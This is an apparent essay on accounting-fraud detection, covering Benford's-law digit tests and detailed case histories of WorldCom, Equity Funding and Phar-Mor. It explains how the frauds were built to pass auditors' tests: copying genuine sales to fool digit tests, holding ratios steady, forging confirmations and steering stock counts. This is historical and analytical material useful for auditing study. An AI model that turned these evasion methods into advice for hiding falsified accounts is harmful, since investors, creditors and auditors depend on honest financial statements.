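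Amiram, Bozanic and Rouen (2015), in *Financial Statement Errors*, nevertheless found useful information in the annual accounts of many companies. They measured how far all the figures in a company's statements for a year deviated from Benford's law. When a company had issued corrected accounts, the corrected version followed the law more closely than the misstated version for the same year. The measure also helped predict which accounts the SEC would later pursue. As with the ratio scores, an average difference across companies does not reliably identify misstatements at any one company.

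Their simulations introduced errors into only some of the figures, which disturbs the digits, whereas inflating every figure by the same proportion does not. Suppose a company's sales records follow Benford's law and someone multiplies every one by 1.2. The records that now start with 1 used to lie between 0.833 and 1.667 times a power of ten. The top of that range is twice the bottom, as it is for the range from 1 to 2, so the share of records starting with 1 is still log₁₀(2), or 30.1 percent. The shares for the other digits don't change either, whatever the multiplier. Converting a set of accounts from dollars into yen therefore doesn't affect the test.

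A manager can also pass a digit test by copying genuine sales. Duplicating every sale doubles the count for each digit and leaves the shares unchanged, while copying a random selection changes the shares only by chance. An auditor can search for exact duplicates, but the manager can change the dates and customers and multiply the amounts by some factor, and the digits will still look as natural as those of the genuine sales.

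Invented numbers may pass a first-digit test. Diekmann (2007), in *Not the First Digit!*, asked participants in experiments to make up regression coefficients, the estimates that social scientists publish in tables. The frequency of first digits in the invented numbers declined from 1 to 9 in much the same way as in genuine ones. The second, third and fourth digits fitted Benford's law less well, and Diekmann concluded that tests should concentrate on these. Later digits are closer to evenly distributed in genuine data, so an investigator needs more numbers to spot a departure. People may also invent invoice amounts differently from regression coefficients.

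Language models may have a similar bias when they generate numbers. *Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025) tested open language models on arithmetic and other number problems whose correct answers used all digits equally often. The models produced low digits too often, in a pattern resembling Benford's law, which the researchers traced to the models' training text. The study examined wrong answers, not forged accounts, but a model with this bias could produce plausible first digits without being asked to. A forger can do this more reliably with a short program that draws amounts directly from the Benford distribution.

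## WorldCom: a cost ratio held at 42 percent

Neither the M-score nor the auditor's comparisons flagged WorldCom in 2001. Over three years, as the business got worse, WorldCom's executives changed whatever accounts they needed to keep one ratio steady.

WorldCom carried phone calls and data, but it owned only part of the network it used, so it paid other companies to carry many calls part of the way. A call from Chicago to Paris might start on a local phone company's line and finish on a French company's line, and WorldCom owed money to both companies. These payments, called line costs, made up about half of its expenses from 1999 to 2001.

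Managers and outside analysts tracked line costs as a share of revenue. At a ratio of 42 percent, WorldCom had $58 of every $100 in revenue left for other expenses and profit. The company had grown by buying other companies, and it told shareholders that the combined network would help keep line costs down, so a steady ratio also seemed to show that this strategy was working.

By late 2000 the real ratio was rising. WorldCom had signed long, fixed-price leases for network capacity, but the expected traffic never came, and ending the leases early meant heavy penalties. Competitors were also cutting their prices, and WorldCom had to follow. If line costs and traffic stay the same, a 10 percent fall in prices raises a ratio of 42 percent to 46.7 percent.

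Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers (2003), in *Report of Investigation*, found that WorldCom reported a cost ratio of about 42 percent quarter after quarter when the true ratio typically exceeded 50 percent, although their own figures for the first three quarters of 2001 are slightly lower, at 49 or 50 percent. The three men had joined WorldCom's board to investigate the fraud. They could not interview the main executives or anyone from the auditor, Arthur Andersen, so their account is firmer on what people did to the books than on what they were thinking.

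### Releasing accruals, 1999 and 2000

Bills from other phone companies could arrive months after the calls, so each month WorldCom recorded an accrual for the amount it estimated it owed. These estimates were difficult, especially for foreign calls, because the price per minute was sometimes not yet settled. If an accrual of $100 million turned out to be $8 million too high, WorldCom could properly "release" the surplus by taking $8 million off the current quarter's line costs.

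Scott Sullivan, the finance chief, and David Myers, the controller, had staff release accruals whether or not there was a surplus, sometimes without anyone having analysed the account. When there was a surplus, managers might save it for a bad quarter. They also used accruals meant for other expenses, such as tax, to reduce line costs. For one release of $239 million, the only support on file was a Post-it note with the amount written on it. The releases grew from $40 million in the second quarter of 1999 to $828 million in the third quarter of 2000, and totalled about $3.3 billion.

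This method could not last, because the bills still arrived and by the end of 2000 WorldCom had few accruals left to release. Myers nevertheless told managers to get back to the ratio reported for the first quarter of 2000, which was 41 percent, a figure lowered by $493 million of improper releases. Staff calculated that matching it with real savings would require cutting domestic line costs by $1.5 billion a year and internet line costs by another $700 million, and they regarded the plan as fantasy.

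### Recording costs as assets, from 2001

On 17 April 2001, WorldCom's managers expected a cost ratio of about 50 percent for the first quarter and had run out of ways to lower it. Nine days later, the company announced a ratio of 42 percent.

The difference came mainly from treating operating costs as investments. An operating cost reduces profit at once, but when a company builds something that will last, such as a cable, it capitalises the cost, which means recording it as an asset on the balance sheet and deducting it from profit gradually over the asset's life. In July 2000, an employee had suggested capitalising the cost of unused network capacity, and Myers had agreed that the accounting rules did not support it. WorldCom's own policy also prohibited it. From the first quarter of 2001 to the first quarter of 2002, WorldCom capitalised $3.5 billion of line costs anyway, under the label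 "prepaid capacity".

For the second quarter of 2001, an employee at headquarters made two top-side entries on 17 July, after the quarter had ended. The first moved $560 million from line costs to "construction in progress", an account for unfinished building projects. The second moved $50 million from line costs to overheads.

| Second quarter of 2001 | Before the two entries | As reported |
|---|---|---|
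| Line costs | $4,340 million | $3,730 million |
| Line costs as a share of revenue | about 49% | 42% |
| Pre-tax result | $401 million loss | $159 million profit |

The first entry accounts for the whole change in profit. The second left profit alone, since overheads are an expense too, but it took more than half a percentage point off the ratio. Anyone who wanted to report 42 percent could work out the total needed:

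amount to remove = actual line costs − 0.42 × revenue

The reported figures imply revenue of about $8.9 billion, which makes the answer roughly $610 million. Sullivan later said that he had based the amounts on estimates of unused capacity, but Beresford and colleagues found no such calculation. They concluded that the entries' only consistent result was a ratio of 42 percent. A director who reported on capital spending had suspected as much at the time.

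WorldCom had actually paid the other phone companies, so the executives did not need to invent cash. Bank confirmations would have matched the books, because the false part was the description of what the money had bought.

### Making the other figures agree

Moving the costs created new mismatches that staff had to remove. For example, the company's asset register now fell short of its accounts. In August 2001 the property accountants turned the first quarter's $544 million into ten fibre-optic cable assets of exactly $54.4 million each, with a small remainder in an eleventh. In September they did much the same with the second quarter's $560 million. These changes moved both sums out of the construction account shortly before Andersen tested it. Beresford and colleagues think this was the purpose, although an employee had also complained that WorldCom was not depreciating the growing balance.

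Reported line costs had also fallen well below budget, which would have looked odd when executives were demanding cuts. In September the budget staff was told to retroactively lower the 2001 line-cost budget by $2.7 billion. Anyone who later compared reported costs with the budget would have found a much smaller gap.

Auditors usually prefer monthly and regional figures to company-wide totals, but WorldCom prepared special versions of some of its detailed figures for Andersen. After the third quarter of 2001, staff altered the monthly revenue report by moving $211 million of headquarters adjustments into the sales regions, where Andersen could not see them as separate items. They spread the amounts over July, August and September to remove a jump at the end of the quarter, and added a few million dollars where a region's revenue was falling. The executive who gave Andersen the report said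 the changes corrected classification mistakes, but the employees who made them said they were meant to keep Andersen from asking questions. WorldCom kept using the original version internally.

### What Andersen looked for

Andersen rated WorldCom a "maximum risk" client every year from 1999 to 2001, citing the volatile industry, the planned acquisitions and the company's need for a high share price to pay for them. Yet it judged the risk of fraud to be moderate at most, and its testing hardly changed. In June 2001 the audit team met to think of ways management could falsify the accounts. It identified improper capitalisation and top-side entries, but decided they were unlikely and that its existing procedures were adequate.

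Those procedures relied mainly on WorldCom's internal controls. Andersen also compared items in the accounts with those from the previous quarter and the same quarter a year earlier. It used software for some of these comparisons after the second and third quarters of 2001. When nothing varied unusually, the auditors concluded that no follow-up was necessary.

WorldCom gave the SEC its *Revised Statement Pursuant to Section 21(a)(1)* in July 2002. According to the statement, on 6 February 2002 Andersen told the audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit, that WorldCom had an effective process for estimating its line costs. Andersen also noted, as a good sign, that line costs had stayed flat at 41.9 percent of revenue for the year.

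The comparison was unlikely to detect the fraud because Andersen's expectation was in effect the previous period's figure, which executives had also falsified. The 2001 ratio of 42 percent matched the 2000 ratio of about 42 percent, which accrual releases had held down. If WorldCom had stopped the fraud in any quarter, the ratio would have jumped and Andersen would probably have asked why.

Beresford and colleagues go further and argue that the lack of variation should itself have raised questions, because WorldCom's ratio barely moved while prices were collapsing and telecoms companies were failing. They write that Andersen seemed "comforted by the absence of variances".

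This criticism is easier to make in hindsight. Suppose an honest company's ratio averages 42 percent, with a standard deviation of 2 points from quarter to quarter. It has about a 20 percent chance of rounding to 42 in any one quarter, and about 1 chance in 660 of doing so in four consecutive quarters if the quarters are independent. Leases that last for years make them dependent, so a steady run is more likely than that. An auditor who examines hundreds of ratios will also find a few steady ones by luck, and some honest managers hit their cost targets. An auditor who investigated every flat ratio as well as every moving one would have no way to decide where to stop.

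The criticism is much stronger if the auditor has a specific reason to expect the ratio to change. Andersen advertised its expertise in telecoms and could have based a forecast on falling prices and half-empty leased lines. If it had forecast a ratio of 47 percent for the second quarter of 2001, the gap between that and the reported 42 percent would have been about $440 million, nearly three times the quarter's reported profit. The flat ratio was suspicious because it was far from a sensible forecast, which Andersen would have needed to make without using WorldCom's past ratios.

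### Other reasons the audit failed

Andersen repeatedly asked for access to the computerised general ledger, the company's main record of accounting entries. WorldCom refused, and Andersen apparently never told the audit committee. The lack of access may have mattered more than Andersen's choice of comparisons. When a manager in WorldCom's operations group gained access in May 2002, he found the false entries, which were enormous and mostly in round numbers, in about ten minutes. WorldCom's executives also decided which employees could talk to the auditors and reprimanded at least one who had told them too much.

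Andersen made its own mistakes with the software, in several cases comparing one quarter's accounts for WorldCom Group, which was only part of the business, with another quarter's accounts for the whole company. Beresford and colleagues could not easily reproduce the program and don't know whether it would have found anything if Andersen had used it correctly. A correct comparison of the line-cost ratio would probably have shown very little, since the executives had already levelled it.

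The tests of details had a different weakness. Andersen checked small samples of construction projects and, according to one employee, Myers said that it chose them from the forms that authorised the spending. The capitalised line costs had no such forms, so a sample chosen this way could never include them. Andersen's own papers also showed that projects totalling $2.7 billion had left the construction account in the first nine months of 2001, while a schedule from WorldCom showed $5.6 billion. The false entries may explain some of the difference, but there is no sign that Andersen looked into it.

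The court that handled WorldCom's bankruptcy appointed an examiner, Dick Thornburgh, whose staff were able to interview some of Andersen's auditors. In *Third and Final Report of Dick Thornburgh, Bankruptcy Court Examiner*, Thornburgh (2004) held the executives most responsible because they falsified the accounts and deceived the auditors. But he also thought WorldCom had grounds to sue Andersen for malpractice or negligence. He had earlier criticized Andersen for accepting limits on its access, relying on management's word and skipping tests that its own risk ratings called for.

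Melvin Dick, the partner in charge of the 2001 audit, defended Andersen before Congress on 8 July 2002 (House Committee on Financial Services, *Wrong Numbers*, 2002). He pointed to management's responsibility for the accounts and to the limits of what an audit can promise. He said his team had asked management every quarter whether there were any significant top-side entries and had been told there were none. The team had also run analytical procedures on line costs, revenue and plant, used "sophisticated auditing software", and found nothing to suggest that it needed to do more work.

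Dick was right that WorldCom's management had deceived his team. Sullivan and Myers later told KPMG, the firm that replaced Andersen, that they had never informed Andersen of the capitalised costs. But the two checks Dick cited in his defence are weak against this kind of fraud. Andersen put its question about top-side entries to the people who were ordering them, and it used software to look for variations that the same people had removed. Paul Kanjorski, a congressman from Pennsylvania, objected that auditors who presume dishonest executives are honest only certify the fraud.

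### Where the figures did not fit

WorldCom recorded most of the costs it removed from the line-cost accounts as capital spending, the money a company puts into long-lived assets. It reported capital spending of $2.235 billion for the first quarter of 2001 but had spent only $1.691 billion. The board had ordered cuts, and the reports it received showed a decline, but actual spending was falling much faster.

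Ron Beaumont, the chief operating officer, noticed in 2001 that WorldCom's published capital spending didn't match the figures from his own staff, who did most of the spending. He asked Sullivan about it, never got an explanation he understood, and dropped the matter because he trusted Sullivan. By spring 2002 WorldCom was telling analysts to expect about $5 billion of capital spending for the year, while Sullivan was telling the operations staff to keep it to $2.4 billion.

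WorldCom's suppliers may have noticed as well. Two WorldCom network managers recalled that sales representatives from Nortel, an equipment maker, were disappointed at not getting their fair share of the spending. Nortel had its own record of what WorldCom bought from it, which Sullivan could not edit. One supplier can lose business for many reasons, but an auditor could have asked the largest suppliers for their sales to WorldCom and compared the total with the spending WorldCom reported.

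WorldCom's tax return for 2000 contained another mismatch. On the return, the company deducted exactly $688 million of line costs that it had not deducted from the profit it reported to shareholders, and it had to list the difference on a separate schedule. Beresford and colleagues found no evidence that Andersen asked about the difference.

### How internal audit found the entries

WorldCom's internal auditors came close to finding the fraud in late 2001. During a review of capital spending, they received a chart that listed $2.3 billion under "Corporate" for the first nine months of the year. The group that ran the entire network had spent $2.9 billion. One of the auditors asked what the corporate projects were. A new chart soon replaced the first, and the final audit report listed corporate spending as $174 million, with a footnote that this excluded line costs and some other items. The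 team, which was focused on operations at the time and reported largely to Sullivan, did not pursue the matter.

Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, brought forward a follow-up review in May 2002. On 29 May her team asked why several internal reports on capital spending disagreed. The department that produced the monthly report had been keeping two versions, one with the capitalised line costs and one without, and had widely distributed only the version without them. The department's director said that some of the difference was "prepaid capacity", a term the internal auditors had apparently never heard.

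Sullivan asked Cooper to postpone the review. According to a memo by Cooper that WorldCom gave the SEC, he also said the transfers had begun in the third quarter of 2001, two quarters later than they had. Cooper continued the review, and one of her managers got into the journal-entry system and quickly found the entry for the first quarter of 2002. On 17 June Myers admitted to Cooper that he had no support for the entries and said he would not create any.

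Sullivan argued to the directors that the costs belonged in later years, when the unused capacity would bring in revenue. KPMG and Andersen both rejected this argument. On 25 June 2002 WorldCom announced that it had wrongly moved $3.852 billion out of line costs, and it filed for bankruptcy less than a month later. Beresford and colleagues counted more than $9 billion of false or unsupported entries.

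## Equity Funding: invented insurance policies with invented lapses and claims

Managers at Equity Funding, a Los Angeles company that sold mutual funds and life insurance, invented customers, whereas WorldCom's executives misdescribed real spending. By the end of 1972, Equity Funding's life insurer listed $3.2 billion of insurance in force, the total it would owe if everyone it insured died. About $2.1 billion of this was fictitious, according to the *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975), published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants. After the company collapsed in 1973, the AICPA had set up the committee to decide whether auditing standards needed to change.

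### The product and the first false entries

Equity Funding's main product was a ten-year package. Each year the customer bought shares in a mutual fund and pledged them as security for a loan, which paid the premium on a life insurance policy. In the AICPA's example, $1,000 of shares secured a $400 loan. After ten years the customer sold enough shares to repay the loans with interest, and came out ahead if the shares had gained more than the repayment. The company earned commissions on the shares and the insurance, and interest on the loans.

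The group's parent company was listed on the New York Stock Exchange. A marketing affiliate sold the packages and kept the loan records. In 1967 the group bought a life insurer, which then issued most of the policies.

The fraud started in 1964 or earlier with the loans. Staff recorded loans that no customer had taken out and commissions that nobody had earned, which raised reported profits and supported the share price. Grosman (1976), the partner in charge of the audit that followed the collapse, found in *How to audit a known fraud* that until at least 1969 this took only one accounting entry a month or a quarter. By the end of 1972, $61 million of the loans, or 61 percent, were fictitious. The company was probably never profitable, according to the bankruptcy trustee's findings, which the US District Court for the Central District of California summarised in *Matter of Equity Funding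 Corp. of America* (1975).

### How invented policies produced cash

False loans improved the reported profit but brought in no money. Invented insurance policies did, because the insurer could sell them to other insurers.

In reinsurance, one insurer pays another to take over some of its risk, or sells it a block of policies outright. The buyer pays up front, takes on the future claims, and receives most of the premiums from later years. Robertson (1973), in *Those daring young con men of equity funding*, put the usual price at 100 to 120 percent of the first year's premium. Equity Funding's insurer got about 180 percent, partly because it guaranteed that customers accounting for 85 percent of the premiums would renew in the second year. The insurer kept the first year's premium as part of the payment, and the reinsurer sent the other 80 percent in cash. On an invented policy with a $1,000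 premium, the insurer received $800.

A year later, the insurer had to start passing on 90 percent of the renewal premiums, but an invented policy had no customer to pay them. If 15 percent of customers supposedly dropped out, the insurer owed an average of $765 for each invented policy with a $1,000 annual premium. The obvious way to raise the money was to invent and sell more policies.

The table shows how fast this grows, starting with invented policies that carry $1 million of premiums. It assumes that 15 percent of policies lapse each year and that the insurer pays the reinsurers only with cash from newly invented policies.

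| Year | Owed to reinsurers on old policies | Premiums on new invented policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | $1.00 million |
| 2 | $0.77 million | $0.96 million |
| 3 | $1.38 million | $1.73 million |
| 4 | $2.50 million | $3.12 million |
| 5 | $4.51 million | $5.64 million |

After the second year, the amount of new business needed grows by about 81 percent a year. An insurance accountant's fuller calculation for Robertson gave a slightly slower rate. Starting from the same $1 million of premiums, the company would have to invent $250 million of insurance by the fifth year and over $3.7 billion in the tenth year alone.

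These sums only pay for policies already invented. Investors also expected higher profits every year, which required inventing more policies. In 1970 the insurer contributed 43 percent of the group's reported profit. Without it, the group's profit would have fallen by 24 percent, but with it the group reported a rise of 9 percent. Robertson thinks the invented policies began that year, while the AICPA dates them to 1969.

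### Making the insurer's figures agree

A life insurer's policies affect many of its other figures. The insurer pays commissions to salespeople and buys credit reports and medical examinations on applicants. It sets aside a reserve for future claims and pays state taxes on its premiums. Every year some customers stop paying and some die. If a company invented policies without adjusting these figures, an auditor or state examiner could notice that costs, lapses and deaths were too low for a business of that size.

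The AICPA describes how staff at Equity Funding's insurer falsified expenses so that commissions, credit reports and medical fees stayed in normal proportion to premium income. They calculated reserves on all the policies, real or invented, that the insurer had not passed to reinsurers. Insurers may spread the costs of winning customers over later years, and the staff recorded these costs for the invented customers as though those customers were real.

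The insurer paid the states real premium taxes on policies that did not exist. An auditor who compared the false premiums with the tax authorities' receipts would therefore have found that they agreed, even though the receipts were held outside the company.

Equity Funding also invented lapses and deaths in a plausible pattern, mainly to deceive the reinsurers. *In the Matter of The Boston Company Institutional Investors, Inc* (Markun, 1978) records a former employee's allegation that staff ran the invented business according to actuarial tables, which give the expected rate of deaths at each age. Inventing deaths was also attractive because the reinsurer was responsible for the claims. Lapses reduced the renewal premiums that the insurer owed, though the insurer's 85 percent guarantee limited the saving in the second year.

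Staff also had to avoid entering all the false business in one month or quarter, because a comparison over time would have shown a sudden jump. In 1972, and perhaps earlier, they used a computer to rebuild the insurer's journals, policy files and general ledger for the entire year, and spread the false entries across it. Even monthly comparisons would have shown steady growth. The press called the case a computer fraud, but the AICPA preferred "computer-assisted fraud", because staff made the main false entries by hand and could have done the rest by hand too, with an enormous amount of clerical work.

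The group's structure also helped hide the fraud. At most insurers, an invented policy would soon look odd because no customer paid for it. But Equity Funding's insurer received no cash from the customer even on a genuine package. In the first year, it owed the marketing affiliate a commission about as large as the premium, so the two amounts cancelled out. Later premiums reached it through the parent in lump sums that no auditor could match to individual policies.

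The insiders still needed to know which policies were false, if only to avoid sending out bills for them, so they gave these policies special department numbers or billing codes. Much of the false business belonged to "Department 99", which the company described as mass marketing, such as mail-order sales. Some data-processing employees knew that Department 99 never billed anyone, and wondered why.

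### False documents and diverted confirmations

The staff had only made totals agree with other totals. The insiders also needed documents to pass tests of details, and they mostly produced these on request. When an auditor selected an invented policy, the insiders forged an application and medical report, or handed over papers from a real policy that had ended. The company also set up a small office to create a file for every invented policy, but the clerks there were far behind when the fraud came out.

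For the 1972 audit of the loans, staff printed a list that repeated genuine loans until the total matched the false figure in the ledger. The list left out the borrowers' names and part of each account number, which hid the repetition and made about 20,000 real customers look like 50,000. Because each amount was copied from a genuine loan, a digit test would probably have found nothing unusual.

The auditors chose 2,000 of these loans to confirm with the borrowers. According to Robertson, an insider ran the sample back through the computer to find the repeats, and substituted other names and addresses, some of them belonging to friends who could be persuaded to reply. The insurer also claimed to hold $24 million of bonds at a Chicago bank. The insiders rented an address in the city under a name similar to the bank's, had the auditors' letter to the bank sent there, and signed the reply themselves.

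The closest outside check came from Ranger National, a reinsurer that sent accountants from the large firm Peat, Marwick, Mitchell to examine the policies it was buying. Early in 1971, they found problems, such as missing files, in more than 20 percent of their sample. Fred Levin, the executive in charge of insurance, would not let auditors write to policyholders because it would "upset the salesmen". The accountants wrote to the salesmen instead, through Equity Funding's branch offices, and received confirmations for 49 of 66 letters. One participant in the fraud had the impression that headquarters had told the branches to confirm whatever they received. When the accountants returned later that year, the insurer's officials said they were too busy to help, so the accountants left and never came back.

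### Where the books disagreed

The insurer and the marketing affiliate were on opposite sides of the same transactions, so a premium the affiliate owed the insurer should have appeared as the same amount in both companies' books. The balances between the companies did not match because the false loans at the affiliate and the false policies at the insurer were separate schemes, and nobody coordinated the entries.

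The group had to clear the balances before each year-end because state regulators did not count money owed by an affiliate as an asset when judging whether an insurer had enough capital. In 1971 the parent sent the insurer $16 million in cash and recorded the payment as a purchase of commercial paper, which is short-term company debt. In 1972 it claimed to pay the insurer with $24 million of nonexistent bonds, supposedly held by the Chicago bank, and recorded another $8 million of fictitious commercial paper in its own accounts. This removed the mismatch inside the group but relied on a false claim about a bank the insiders did not control.

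The loan records had a simpler flaw. A company normally keeps an account for each borrower and a control account in the general ledger for the total. The staff had raised the total without creating individual loans to match. When Grosman and his colleagues arrived, the ledger showed about $108 million and the detailed computer file $43 million, and they eventually established that no valid loans existed beyond those in the file. In an earlier year, staff had covered part of the gap by adding $2 million to the total at the bottom of a printout, according to the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Weiner* (1978). Adding up the individual loans would have revealed the extra $2 million.

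The affiliate's commission income and commission expense did not match either. An insurance seller earns commissions and must pay part of them to its agents, but the affiliate's staff invented the income and apparently not the expense. When headquarters combined the group's accounts, someone relabelled other expenses as commissions to restore the normal ratio of expense to income. An auditor who compared the two for the whole group would have found nothing wrong, but the same comparison for the affiliate alone should have shown a large gap.

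An outside company had also published a figure that contradicted Equity Funding's. Equity Funding stated in a later prospectus that it had sold $226.3 million of life insurance in 1966, most of it for Pennsylvania Life, an unrelated insurer. Pennsylvania Life's own prospectus put Equity Funding's sales for it at $58.6 million. Robertson found no sign that an auditor or regulator had noticed the difference before *Barron's*, a financial weekly, reported it in April 1973. Anyone could have compared the two prospectuses years earlier, before Equity Funding invented its first policy.

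### The AICPA's conclusion

In 1975 the AICPA committee concluded that customary audit procedures, properly applied, would have given reasonable assurance of detecting the fraud. It saw little need to change the standards. It said an auditor would normally print the list of loans under their own control, with full names and account numbers, and check its total against the ledger. The auditor would then write to a sample of borrowers and check the shares they had pledged.

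The fraud nevertheless lasted at least nine years, through annual audits. This doesn't disprove the committee's conclusion, which was about audits done properly. The committee did not investigate what the auditors had done. But the words "properly applied" make the conclusion hard to test, because its defenders can call any audit that missed the fraud improper. The committee also represented the profession whose methods were in question.

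The criminal case against the parent's auditors largely supports the committee on the loans. The Ninth Circuit upheld the fraud convictions of Julian Weiner, Marvin Lichtig and Solomon Block. Their working papers contained no requests to confirm the collateral behind the loans, and in one case they noticed an error and left it uncorrected. Block told staff not to pursue some of the areas that contained false information. Lichtig bought Equity Funding shares while auditing the company, and then became its treasurer. This team's nine years of audits are therefore poor evidence of what a competent and independent auditor would have found.

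The policies are a harder case for the committee. Until 1972 the insurer had a different auditor, the large firm Haskins & Sells. It thought the best proof that the policyholders existed was the premium income arriving from the parent, or at least appearing in the accounts between the two companies. The committee said the insurer's auditor should have traced premiums into the marketing affiliate's records or asked the affiliate's auditor to do so. Tracing the premiums itself might well have worked, since the two sets of books did not match. Asking the affiliate's auditor would have meant relying on Weiner's firm, which audited most of the rest of the group.

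Writing directly to policyholders would have avoided this problem, but it was not customary. Auditors saw little reason for an insurer to exaggerate the number of people it might have to pay. The committee accepted that reinsurance could give an insurer a reason, and suggested that auditors sometimes write to policyholders in such cases. In the last week of March 1973, the company's auditors telephoned people listed in some suspicious blocks of policies. Six of the 35 people they reached confirmed that they had the policy.

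Letters to policyholders would have been less conclusive. The insiders had already diverted confirmations of loans and bonds, and could have tried the same with policy confirmations. After the collapse, Grosman and his colleagues wrote to everyone on the insurer's list, and many people with genuine policies never answered, so an auditor who received no reply from a third of a sample would not have known how many of those customers were real.

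The committee made a further exception for dealings with companies that Equity Funding secretly controlled. One in Panama supposedly owed Equity Funding $12.7 million, and one in Liechtenstein $9.1 million. Either company could have confirmed its debt to an auditor, because Equity Funding would have written the reply as well as the accounts.

The committee was probably right about the loans but too confident about the policies. Its most promising test for the policies was one that auditors did not normally use. Two of its five members opposed publishing the report while lawsuits were ongoing. They objected in part that, without recommended changes to procedures, some readers might conclude that the audits had been deficient.

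### Ronald Secrist, Ray Dirks and the collapse

In February 1973, Equity Funding fired Ronald Secrist, an officer who had worked at two of its insurance subsidiaries. Early in March he described the fraud to the New York State Insurance Department and to Ray Dirks, a Wall Street analyst who specialised in insurance shares. Secrist told Dirks that regulators had failed to act on similar charges from other employees.

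The SEC had looked into a report of overstated assets in 1971. Its staff questioned current and former finance officers and accountants, none of whom reported anything improper. According to a staff memo attached to the SEC chairman's testimony, at least one of them had withheld information and apparently tried to extort money from the company's managers in return for silence (Garrett, 1973, *Statement of the Honorable Ray Garrett, Jr*). On 9 March 1973 California's insurance department passed on a vague version of Secrist's allegations. An SEC lawyer suggested that, unless the informant could give details, any inspection should wait until the following year, when more staff would be available. His memo was not typed for a week, and the head of the office, who was ill, did not read it until 26 March.

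Dirks flew to Los Angeles and found former employees who supported Secrist's account. One of them, Patrick Hopper, had done a rough analytical review of 1969 and 1970 sales figures from some of the branches, and calculated that the company was grossly overstating its annual sales.

Outsiders still found the story hard to believe. Dirks had told it to an investment firm that held a large block of the shares, and the firm's fund managers telephoned several reinsurers. One reinsurer called its checks "foolproof", while another described a more gentlemanly arrangement that seemed possible to deceive. Markun records that three of the managers later testified that they had put the chance of a significant fraud at no more than 5 or 10 percent. The firm sold its shares anyway, largely because the rumour alone could ruin the price. Dirks also urged William Blundell of the *Wall Street Journal* to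 write the story, but Blundell declined because he did not believe such a large fraud could go undetected and feared a libel suit, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Dirks v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1983).

As Dirks's clients sold, the share price fell from $26 to less than $15 in two weeks, and the New York Stock Exchange halted trading on 27 March. Examiners from Illinois and California had been at the insurer's offices since mid-March, but by 30 March they had not found any false policies. California seized the insurer that evening based on what former employees had said. The same day, the Illinois examiners visited the Chicago bank and learned that it had never held the bonds.

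Equity Funding filed for bankruptcy on 5 April. A grand jury indicted 22 people, all of whom pleaded guilty or were convicted on at least one count. The SEC censured Dirks for passing inside information to clients who then sold their shares. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1983 because the employees who talked to him had not breached their duty to shareholders by exposing the fraud.

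## Phar-Mor and HealthSouth: false entries shaped to the auditors' known tests

Equity Funding's staff mostly forged documents after an auditor had asked for them. Accountants at Phar-Mor and HealthSouth planned further ahead. Phar-Mor, an American chain of discount drugstores, collapsed in 1992, and the fraud at HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation and surgery centres, came out in 2003. At both companies, staff knew where the auditors would look or how large an item had to be before they asked about it, and placed or sized the false entries to avoid those checks.

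### Phar-Mor's gross margin

Mickey Monus opened the first Phar-Mor store in 1982, and within about ten years the chain had 300 stores and $3 billion in sales. It was losing money by trying to undersell Wal-Mart. Competitors couldn't work out how its prices were so low, and Monus credited "power buying", which meant stocking up whenever a supplier offered a very good deal. Gilmore, Judge and Solman (1994) interviewed Pat Finn, the finance chief, and two of his colleagues for the television documentary *How to Steal $500 Million*. Finn said that when he brought Monus the bad results, Monus crossed them out with a pen and wrote in higher ones.

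A retailer's gross profit is

gross profit = sales − (opening stock + purchases − closing stock)

The part in brackets is the cost of goods sold. Gross margin is gross profit as a share of sales. Auditors can compare it with last year's margin, the budget and the margins of other stores, because theft, price cuts or missing sales would lower it. Every false dollar of closing stock adds a dollar to profit. Closing stock is also the easiest part of the formula to falsify, since it depends on a count and on the value the company gives each item.

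According to MyEducator's *An Example*, Finn inflated inventory to report a margin of about 16.5 percent when the true margin was 14.2 percent. On sales of $3 billion, that difference is $69 million a year.

The false stock then has to keep growing. One year's closing stock is the next year's opening stock, so $69 million of goods that don't exist reduces the following year's profit by $69 million. To report the same margin on the same sales, Finn would have needed $138 million of false stock after two years and $207 million after three. The margin would look steady while stock rose steeply relative to sales.

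Stan Cherelstein, who became Phar-Mor's controller, learned that the accounts for June 1991 were wrong by about $150 million. If the whole error was in inventory and the staff had spread it evenly over 300 stores, each store's books would have overstated its stock by $500,000, or about three weeks' worth of goods. An auditor who compared stock with sales might have noticed, but Finn could have plausibly explained the excess by saying that a fast-growing chain has to fill new stores before they sell much.

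### The bucket account and the four stores

An outside firm counted the stock and reported the amount and retail value at each store. Phar-Mor's accountants then converted the retail values to cost and prepared the journal entries, so they controlled how the count was recorded in the books.

Phar-Mor's staff gathered the losses in a "bucket account" and then moved them to the stores as extra inventory, according to the Financial Accounting Blog (2004). The blog is a weak source, but in a telephone call that Finn recorded, Monus also spoke of a "bucket" that covered the gross profit. Once the staff had emptied the account, it had no balance for an auditor to question. John Anderson, the accounting manager, kept the true figures in a separate ledger.

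The documentary shows how this worked for a $12 million loss. Divided among 129 stores, the loss came to $93,023 each, which the staff could add to a store's stock by overvaluing its goods, for example by valuing a six-pack of Coke at $2.30 when it sold for $1.98. According to the blog, they also double-counted goods, forged purchase invoices, and recorded deliveries as stock without recording the debt to the supplier.

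Phar-Mor's auditor, Coopers & Lybrand, had won the work with a very low bid and wanted to limit its costs. It checked the stock at only four of the 129 stores, and Phar-Mor learned which four months in advance. The executives made sure those stores were fully stocked and could put the false amounts in the other 125. Even if Coopers' counts were accurate, it could not reliably infer the rest of the chain's stock from them.

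If half of the stores had contained false stock and Coopers had chosen four at random without telling anyone, the chance of picking only stores without false stock would have been about 6 percent. With advance notice, Phar-Mor could make sure that none of the four contained any.

A surprise visit would not have been enough if the staff made the false entries afterwards, because they would have known which stores to avoid. Coopers would also have needed to compare the ledger with counts from stores that Phar-Mor did not know it would check. It could have asked the outside counting firm directly for its reports on those stores. The Journal of Accountancy describes a similar weakness within a single site, where managers follow the auditor around, note which items the auditor counts, and later add false stock to the others.

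### Unpaid suppliers and a travel agent's cheque

The false entries kept the margin steady and spread the extra stock thinly enough that no store stood out. In 1989 Coopers approved accounts that showed a record profit. But the entries could not produce cash, so Phar-Mor raised some by charging suppliers for exclusive deals, including $10 million from Coca-Cola to keep Pepsi out of its stores for five years. This did not cover the losses.

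By spring 1991 Phar-Mor was holding back $155 million it owed suppliers. Cherelstein remembered cabinets full of cheques the company had written but could not send because they would have bounced. Some suppliers stopped deliveries, and shoppers began to see empty shelves while the books overstated the stock.

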